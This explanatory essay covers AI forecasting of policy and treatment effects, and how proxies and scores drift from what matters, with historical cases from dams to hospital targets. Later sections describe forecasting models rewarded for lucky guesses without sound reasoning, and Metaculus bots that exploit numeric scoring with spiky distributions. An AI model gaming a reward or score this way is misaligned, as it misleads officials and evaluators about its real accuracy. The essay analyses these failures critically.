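Researchers can score causal forecasts against the results of randomized trials. If a lottery decides who receives a job-training course, the people who receive it and those who don't are alike on average, so the difference in their later earnings measures the effect of the course.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six language models the published plans for economics studies, nearly all randomized trials. The models had no web search and forecast results that first appeared after their training data ended. Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations so that they could be compared across outcomes such as earnings and test scores. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 results from 21 papers.

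| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect every time | 0.040 |

Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a test where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. Many real effects are also small, so the table's comparison with a forecaster who always predicted no effect is more informative. Astra's squared error was about half of that forecaster's. Some of the remaining error came from sampling noise in the trials, which no forecaster could predict.

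The models' uncertainty estimates were also useful. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 75% to 83% of them, and errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider. An official could use such ranges to decide which policies need a trial first.

This is the strongest evidence that AI can forecast effects, but the questions may have been unusually easy. Vivalt could use only studies with detailed plans and results that closely matched the questions, and models tended to do better on longer plans. The paper also doesn't compare the models with human forecasters. In an earlier paper, *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found that people overestimate effects on average, though their combined forecasts are quite informative. Experts in a field were no more accurate than others.

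Another method asks a model to respond as an experiment's participants would, then compares the simulated groups. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) did this with GPT-4 for 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated people also got the direction of effects right in three foreign-policy experiments but could misjudge their size, which a ministry needs to know when weighing a policy against its cost.

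*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested the method on trials of ways to encourage vaccination, and it did much worse at predicting real behavior. Some models' predicted vaccination rates were off by as much as 75 percentage points, and their predictions of the interventions' effects varied erratically in size and direction. Training on data from a pilot helped in Sweden, where a questionnaire had recorded people's attitudes to vaccines, but a simple statistical model using the same answers did about as well. Models could learn how many people get vaccinated without learning what persuades them to, much as a forecaster can predict unemployment accurately without knowing how a stimulus would affect it.

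### Shared theories of what works

Forecasters can also share a wrong theory of cause and effect. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 experts to predict A/B tests, in which a company shows random visitors two versions of a web page to see which works better. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and a majority vote got 24 of 50 tests right. Yet they agreed so often that they counted as only 1.8 independent forecasters. Sixteen votes from AI models counted as about two independent ones. Agreement among advisers may therefore be weak evidence of whether a policy will work.

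When models forecast the effects of policy, the theory they share could be political. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, asked 20 models whether measures examined in published economics studies raised or lowered an outcome. On 878 questions, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers, and the study's finding matched one side's. For example, supporters of intervention might expect a higher minimum wage to sustain employment, while supporters of free markets might expect it to reduce hiring. The models were right 70% of the time when the study favored the interventionist view and 60% when it favored the market view. The gap was 20 points on healthcare and 1 point on trade.

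Part of this gap can be explained without politics, because the studies supported the interventionist view 58% of the time, and anyone who leans toward the more common answer will do better when that answer is right. When the models' answers matched one of the two views, it was the interventionist one about 60% of the time, close to the true share. But 17 of the 20 models had a gap in the same direction, so asking a second model might not reveal the bias. The recent Claude models were an exception and did slightly better when the market view was right.

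### From trials to governments

AI that forecasts trial results well may not forecast the effects of national policies as well. A training course might help 500 people find jobs partly by putting them ahead of other applicants. If the whole country takes the course, that advantage disappears. A national program can also change prices, wages and expectations, which a small trial is unlikely to capture. Only two of the 39 papers that Vivalt first selected did not report randomized studies. They examined bans on phones in schools and limits on buying sugary drinks with food assistance, and two papers are too few to show how well AI forecasts such policies.

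It is hard to tell how much governments relied on AI forecasts of policy effects in 2025 and 2026. Some officials consult chatbots, but Asterisk does not trace any decision to one. Metaculus made an earlier attempt to supply conditional forecasts, with questions of the form "If policy X happens, what will outcome Y be?", but according to Asterisk the people who might use the answers have not adopted them. Alexander imagines defense analysts citing AI forecasts in support of a fighter jet, but doubts that an AI's opposition will make politicians drop policies that experts already oppose.

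When officials use AI forecasters informally, the wording of their questions matters. An official who asks a chatbot what unemployment will be if the stimulus passes is asking for the 6.65% figure, and may take it as a reason to vote against the bill.

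## When what can be scored replaces what matters

Suppose the official asks the right question, and the AI correctly answers that the stimulus will cut unemployment by 0.75 points. This forecast helps only if the unemployment rate tracks what the official wants, which is for people to have work. The rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for a job, so it also falls when some of them give up. The rate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. AI forecasters depend heavily on proxies, because developers can train and score them only on questions with definite answers. Governments have judged policies by such numbers for ninety years, with mixed results.

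### How a proxy fails

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law. In the same decade the psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly, in what is now called Campbell's law, that the more a number is used in public decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to track.

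American police departments showed both effects when their superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers didn't record complaints until they had solved the crimes. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to unsolved burglaries, probably including some that other people had committed, and those who confessed to the most got the best deals. The share of crimes recorded as solved rose.

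Proxies can fail even when nobody cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts with measurement error. Suppose a ministry ranks 1,000 projects by estimated net benefit. The true benefits average zero with a standard deviation of 10, and the estimates have independent errors of the same size. A project with an estimated benefit of 40 is still a good choice, but its expected true benefit is only 20, because projects reach the top of the list partly through lucky errors.

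Rare, large errors are worse. Suppose that 990 of the estimates are exact and the other ten are 100 too high. If the ministry picks the top ten projects, it gets the ten with the errors, and their average true benefit is zero. If it picks the top hundred, the average is about 16, so choosing more strictly gives a worse result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal.

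A proxy can also be accurate in ordinary conditions but fail in extreme ones. A wind gauge may read correctly up to the speed it was built for but too low above it, so it is wrong in the storms that do the most damage.

Finally, people can game the measure. Around 1970, schools in Texarkana hired private contractors to teach struggling pupils and paid them according to the pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on that test.

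### A test for dams and harbors

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds dams, levees and harbors, which members of Congress like to win for their districts. The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed federal flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their estimated costs. The historian Theodore Porter saw the law as an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits", according to the National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004). The Corps compared benefits and costs in dollars and used the comparison as a proxy for whether the project would make the country better off.

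Congress did not specify how to calculate the benefits. In an interview in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Water Resources People and Issues*, the former water official Theodore Schad says this let the Corps count recreation. By 2002, the Corps valued a day of general recreation at between $2.90 and $8.69, depending on how many points a site earned for quality. A hypothetical reservoir might cost $10 million a year, prevent $7 million in flood damage and attract 500,000 day visits. Its benefits would be 85% of its costs at the bottom of that range and 113% at the top, so the project could pass or fail depending on how an engineer rated the site's recreation.

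Sometimes the calculations were wrong. The Corps claimed that deepening the Delaware River's shipping channel would bring benefits of $40.1 million a year. In 2002, *Delaware River Deepening Project*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, identified misapplied growth rates and outdated information, and found credible support for only about $13.3 million a year. By 2006, GAO had reviewed four Corps projects and actions and concluded that the studies behind them generally understated costs and overstated benefits. Four cases may not be typical, but random errors would not generally have favored the projects.

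The National Research Council's deeper objection was that the Corps had to use the comparison of costs and benefits as a strict rule, although it left out who gained and who lost, how uncertain the estimates were, and effects without a clear price, such as damage to biodiversity. Eleven prominent economists had argued in 1996 that agencies should consider cost-benefit analysis without being bound by it.

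### Budgets, body counts and waiting times

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered federal agencies to adopt the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS), which Robert McNamara had introduced at the Defense Department. Agencies had to group their spending by purpose and report what each program cost and produced, as a measure of its contribution to national goals. But they produced masses of paper that had little effect on decisions, and Congress kept approving budgets under the old headings. In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that nobody knew how to do this kind of budgeting and that the attempt was discrediting useful analysis. The government dropped the requirement in 1971.

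A similar faith in numbers shaped reporting from the Vietnam War. Early estimates of enemy casualties had been unbelievably high, so the US military began counting only bodies left on the battlefield, which was meant to give a more cautious figure that someone could check. The military used this count to measure progress in the war, and commanders then used it to judge individual units. Having bodies to count became a goal alongside controlling territory, or in place of it. This corrupted the reports that the count was meant to make more honest, partly because units could easily count a dead civilian as an enemy fighter when guerrillas could be men or women of almost any age.

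English hospitals show that targets can work and be gamed at the same time. From 2001 to 2005 the government gave each hospital trust up to three stars, largely for meeting targets such as short waiting times, which served as a proxy for good care. Managers of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that the share of emergency patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in the spring of 2004.

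Some of this improvement was real, but some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident it could see them in time. The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost vision as a result.

### Cost forecasts and the Green Book

Cost estimates for public works are forecasts, and they are the closest precedent for AI forecasts of policy. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002). Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% across all projects and 45% for railways, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. The researchers concluded that promoters had misled the public to get projects approved,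 because honest estimates should be too high about as often as too low and should improve as forecasters learn from their mistakes.

Selection could explain part of the pattern even if nobody lied. Suppose many projects would all cost the same, and honest estimates are typically off by 20%. If a government approves the half with the lowest estimates, every approved project will overrun, by about 19% on average. But a government that kept records could correct for this, so seventy years without improvement suggests that the people who commissioned the estimates had little reason to want better ones.

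British officials assess such projects using the Treasury's Green Book. They compare the benefits and costs of each option in pounds and use the ratio between them as a measure of value for money. Regional leaders complained for years that this method held back investment outside London and the south-east. A review in 2020 did not satisfy them, and the government began another in January 2025. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) lists a "continued over-emphasis" on the ratio among the six findings of the 2025 review.

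One problem was thresholds. If officials reject every proposal with a ratio below 2, they would turn down a new tram line with a ratio of 1.9 and large benefits that nobody can price, but could still approve one with a ratio of 2.1 and no such benefits. The February 2026 edition tells officials not to use thresholds, and says that even a proposal with a ratio below 1 may be good value. They may use the ratio only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective, so they can't use it to rank a hospital against a road.

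The reform changed how officials should use the ratio more than how they calculate it. According to the London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the review found no conclusive evidence that the method was biased against any region. A former Treasury official writing in Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the ratio's weaker role, but was glad that proposals with low ratios would still face close scrutiny. Without that scrutiny, "benefits that nobody can price" could justify anything a minister wanted.

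The calculation also depends on a judgment about how much the future matters. The Green Book discounts benefits by 3.5% a year for the first 30 years. In 2026 an independent review recommended lowering the rate to 3%, and the Treasury was still considering this in June. A benefit of £100 million in 30 years is worth £35.6 million today at 3.5% and £41.2 million at 3%. Whatever threshold is used, the lower rate would lift some long-lived projects above it.

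### What the numbers prevented

These failures don't show that governments would have done better without the numbers. For American dams, the alternative was for members of Congress to trade votes for each other's projects, or to take the word of the Army Corps of Engineers. Early in the twentieth century people usually took the Corps's word, according to the chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* in Porter's *Trust in Numbers*. Around 1940, railroads, utility companies and rival agencies began to attack the Corps's figures. The agencies first tried to agree on common methods, and when that failed they turned to economic theory for rules. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter, 2007) presents standard rules as an answer to distrust. The rules limited favoritism because the Corps had to give opponents reasons they could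 dispute.

Outsiders could also check the numbers, which they could not have done with a senator's opinion of the channel. Auditors were able to reject two-thirds of the Delaware project's claimed benefits because the Corps had written down how it calculated them. The Corps then redid its analysis, and GAO found in 2010 that the new version had fixed many of the problems. The new analysis also lowered the estimated cost by $56 million, according to GAO's record of its recommendations.

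A comparison with the rest of the UK, which did not use star ratings, also favors the English health targets. Reported waiting times improved more in England. Most patients were probably better off with a shorter wait and some gaming of the targets than with a long wait that managers reported honestly.

Numbers do not always settle an argument, however. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a river basin in Washington state where people have fought over flood control for more than a century. Cost-benefit analysis failed to resolve the dispute and added to it.

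Forecasting tournaments have a similar defense. An expert who says that war "could" break out can never be wrong, so Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic recommend numerical probabilities instead in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (2017). Scoring these probabilities shows which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). Kay, King and Stirling prefer broader, more conditional advice, which would rely less on proxies but make it harder to judge the adviser afterward.

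### Questions that can be scored and questions that matter

Tetlock has long acknowledged a weakness of forecasting tournaments, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A question is rigorous if its answer will settle who was right, preferably soon, and relevant if it bears on what somebody should do. "Will two navies exchange fire in the South China Sea this year?" is rigorous. "Will the great powers fight a nuclear war in the 2030s?" matters far more, but nobody can score the forecasts until it is too late to use them.

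AI makes this trade-off sharper because developers use resolved questions to train models as well as to test them. A training question needs an answer that the developer knows and the model does not. Lee and colleagues explain that this rules out much past data. If a model's knowledge ends in January and its developer trains it in October, each question has to open after January and resolve by October, so none can span more than nine months. Training on ten-year questions in the same way would require a model that knows nothing about the past ten years. Lee and colleagues suggest also using invented events and real events that the model barely remembers. The barely remembered events could allow questions that span longer periods, but invented events have no real outcomes to learn from.

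Forecasting habits that work over short periods can fail over long ones. Suppose a government has a 1% chance of collapsing in any given month. A model trained on one-month questions correctly learns to answer "almost certainly not". But over ten years, the chance of a collapse is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. A forecaster that estimated the monthly risk accurately could calculate this, but one that had only learned to predict no change would be badly wrong.

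The score alone does not distinguish these two forecasters. Lee and colleagues warn that models can earn rewards without learning to reason properly more easily in forecasting than in other tasks. Bad reasoning rarely produces the right answer to a long calculation, but a guess on a yes-or-no question is often right. Training can then reinforce the bad reasoning along with the lucky answer.

Benchmarks favor short-term questions even when their designers include long-term ones. Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions a month, half of which resolve in two months and half in five years. After a year, about 500 of the short-term questions can be scored, but none of the long-term ones can. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes this pattern in early 2026, when the resolved questions were mostly short-term ones with plenty of data and the longer-range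 questions that needed more judgment were still pending.

Scoring long-term questions as soon as they resolve can make things worse. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether something will happen within four years, and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over that period. After one year, seven or eight questions will have resolved "yes" and none will have resolved "no", because a question can't resolve "no" until the deadline.

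| Forecast on every question | Brier score after one year | Brier score after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.57 |

The worse forecaster looks almost perfect for the first year. A benchmark can avoid this by waiting until each question's deadline to score it, but then its early scores again come only from questions with short deadlines.

Questions must also resolve clearly, which further limits what can be asked. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, even though it had written them to be scored. A ministry may want to know whether a ceasefire has made people safer, but a tournament designer trying to avoid annulments will ask whether both governments signed it.

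Users can ask an AI forecaster the harder question, as Alexander did about colds in 2040, but a good record on next month's events could make its answers to such questions seem more reliable than they are. Officials may also give more attention to the subjects with the best forecasts. A health minister who gets a daily forecast of emergency waiting times, and nothing comparable about whether patients feel respected, will probably focus more on waiting times. The evidence for this comes from cases like the Bristol Eye Hospital, not from studies of officials who use AI.

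### Bots that raised their scores without better judgment

Metaculus found that some developers had designed bots to exploit its scoring. On a numeric question, a forecaster submits a curve showing how likely each value is, and the score depends on how high the curve is at the true value. One question was how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. A person who expects about 60 draws a smooth hump around 60, which gives some probability to impossible results such as 60.5. Some bots moved the probability from the fractions to the whole numbers. Metaculus calls the resulting row of spikes a "porcupine distribution".

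If the spikes cover half the range, the curve is twice as high at every whole number. Doubling the probability of the true outcome adds 69 points (100 × ln 2) on the scale Metaculus uses to compare teams on yes-or-no questions. That is more than three times the bot team's average deficit in the second quarter of 2025. The bot gains this advantage whether Airbus delivers 50 aircraft or 70, so the extra points don't measure its judgment.

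The spikes are correct in that Airbus can deliver only whole aircraft, but everyone knows that, and an airline planning its fleet learns nothing from them. The trick favored bots, which submit their curves through a program, while people have to shape theirs by clicking on a screen. When Metaculus finds such a question, it converts it to a format in which forecasters give a probability to each whole number. That spring, the bot team did better than the professionals only on numeric questions, so any question with this flaw that Metaculus missed could have exaggerated the bots' advantage there.

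Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that place almost no probability within a question's allowed range, partly to avoid astronomically bad scores. The rule applies to people too, so the comparison between bots and people is fair in that respect. But it means that bots aren't penalized for their worst numeric forecasts. A ministry running the same bot would have no such filter unless it built one.

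Repeated entries can raise the best score even if nobody tries to exploit the rules. ForecastBench tests new systems every two weeks, and one superforecaster quoted by Good Judgment expected some system to pass the human mark eventually "by chance". If luck typically shifts each score by 2 points, the top scorer among 20 equally good systems will land about 3.7 points above its true level on average. This is the same error as in the ranking of 1,000 projects, and testing the winner on new questions would correct it.

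### Where past appraisal is a poor guide

Events regularly test AI forecasts, unlike the Corps's estimate. The Corps could defend that estimate indefinitely because nobody could observe what trade on the Delaware would have been without the deeper channel. Promoters who underestimated the cost of a railway usually got it built anyway, but an AI forecaster that always underestimated costs would soon have a bad score, provided somebody kept one. For questions that resolve soon, the Brier score is also a much better proxy than a count of bodies or solved crimes, because users want accurate forecasts. Most of the gap between the score and the goal comes from which questions people ask.

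Forecasters also don't run the hospitals, so a bot that predicts waiting times has no incentive to leave patients in ambulances. Campbell's law would apply much more directly if a government used AI forecasts to decide who gets money.

Suppose agencies must show an AI forecast of how many jobs a program will create, and the forecast typically varies by 5% with the wording of the proposal. An agency could write 20 versions, pay $8 for a forecast of each, and submit the version with the highest one. This would raise the forecast by about 9% for $160, without changing the program. In this respect AI forecasts are easier to game than the Corps's studies were, because no agency could afford to run 20 full studies and keep the best. The finance ministry could prevent this by writing the program descriptions itself and averaging several runs.

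### Small questions that bear on a large one

Karger and colleagues propose several ways to make scored questions more relevant. The simplest is to replace one distant question with a cluster of near-term ones. To learn whether AI will cause major disruption in office jobs by 2040, forecasters would predict several early signs that can be checked within a few years. Each sign should be strongly linked to the distant outcome and only weakly linked to the other signs.

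The arithmetic shows why both properties matter. If k signs each have a correlation r with the outcome and a correlation ρ with each other, their average has a correlation with the outcome of

kr / √(k + k(k − 1)ρ).

If five signs each have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, their average has a correlation of 0.76 with it when the signs' correlation with each other is 0.1, but only 0.46 when it is 0.7. Five signs that all measure progress on coding tests would therefore be only slightly more informative than one. A varied set is also harder to game, because someone would have to distort several measures at once.

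The weakness is that nobody knows r. Estimating it would require many past cases in which both the signs and the distant outcome are known, but there has been only one transition to advanced AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how quickly such links weaken over time. The people or models that choose the signs could also share a mistaken theory of what causes what.

A more demanding method arranges the questions in a tree, so that each answer affects the next. To judge whether a question belongs in the tree, Karger and colleagues compare forecasts of the later outcome if the early event happens with forecasts if it doesn't. They divide the difference between the two average forecasts by how much forecasters disagree with each other in each case. In their illustration, forecasters give a 45% chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 if AI passes a demanding software test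 by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. If forecasters typically differ by 10 percentage points, the question scores 3.5. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series scores zero because the answer doesn't change the forecast of the later outcome.

This selects questions whose answers would change forecasters' minds, which tracks relevance more closely than clean resolution does. But it measures what forecasters believe about the link, not whether the link exists. The software test is also a proxy, since a model could pass because it saw the problems in training.

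Karger and colleagues propose scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other when a question may never resolve. Accurate forecasters would be randomly divided into separate teams. Each team would predict the other's median forecast and get feedback within days instead of decades. In the researchers' earlier tests, people who predicted each other's forecasts were often as accurate about events as people who predicted the events directly. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two teams can agree because they share a misconception.

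That weakness could make the method useless with AI forecasters. Two teams of agents running on the same model might both give a 3% chance to a disaster whose true chance is 20%. Each would predict the other's answer almost perfectly and earn an excellent score. The method would need teams whose errors differ, with people on at least one team.

Graded explanations keep a link to real events. A forecaster writes an explanation, other forecasters read it, and the writer earns points if their forecasts improve. For a reader who starts at probability p and moves by Δ, the writer's credit is

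(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An explanation that moves a reader from 40% to 60% earns 0.20 if the event happens and loses 0.20 if it doesn't. Over many questions, an argument that is persuasive but wrong costs its author points. AI could make this cheap, since a developer can run a forecaster on hundreds of questions with and without each explanation.

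This could also help with lucky guesses, because training would reward reasoning that helps others forecast, not just a correct final number. Lee and colleagues likewise propose extra rewards and smaller sub-questions that would reduce the reward for guessing. But only forecasts on questions that resolve can be scored, so trust in explanations about the 2040s would still have to be based on how well explanations about next year had scored.

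People may also be hard to persuade. Later in 2022, Karger, Tetlock and others held a tournament on catastrophic risks in which superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments for months. The two groups still disagreed widely about the danger from AI.

Better measures can reduce these problems, but *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) describes some forms of them as unavoidable. Outsiders have often found the damage, as when an independent evaluator caught the Texarkana contractors teaching the test and Congress's auditors caught the errors in the Delaware study. A ministry that relies on AI forecasts could pay someone with no stake in them to look for important questions it has stopped asking because forecasters can't be scored on them.
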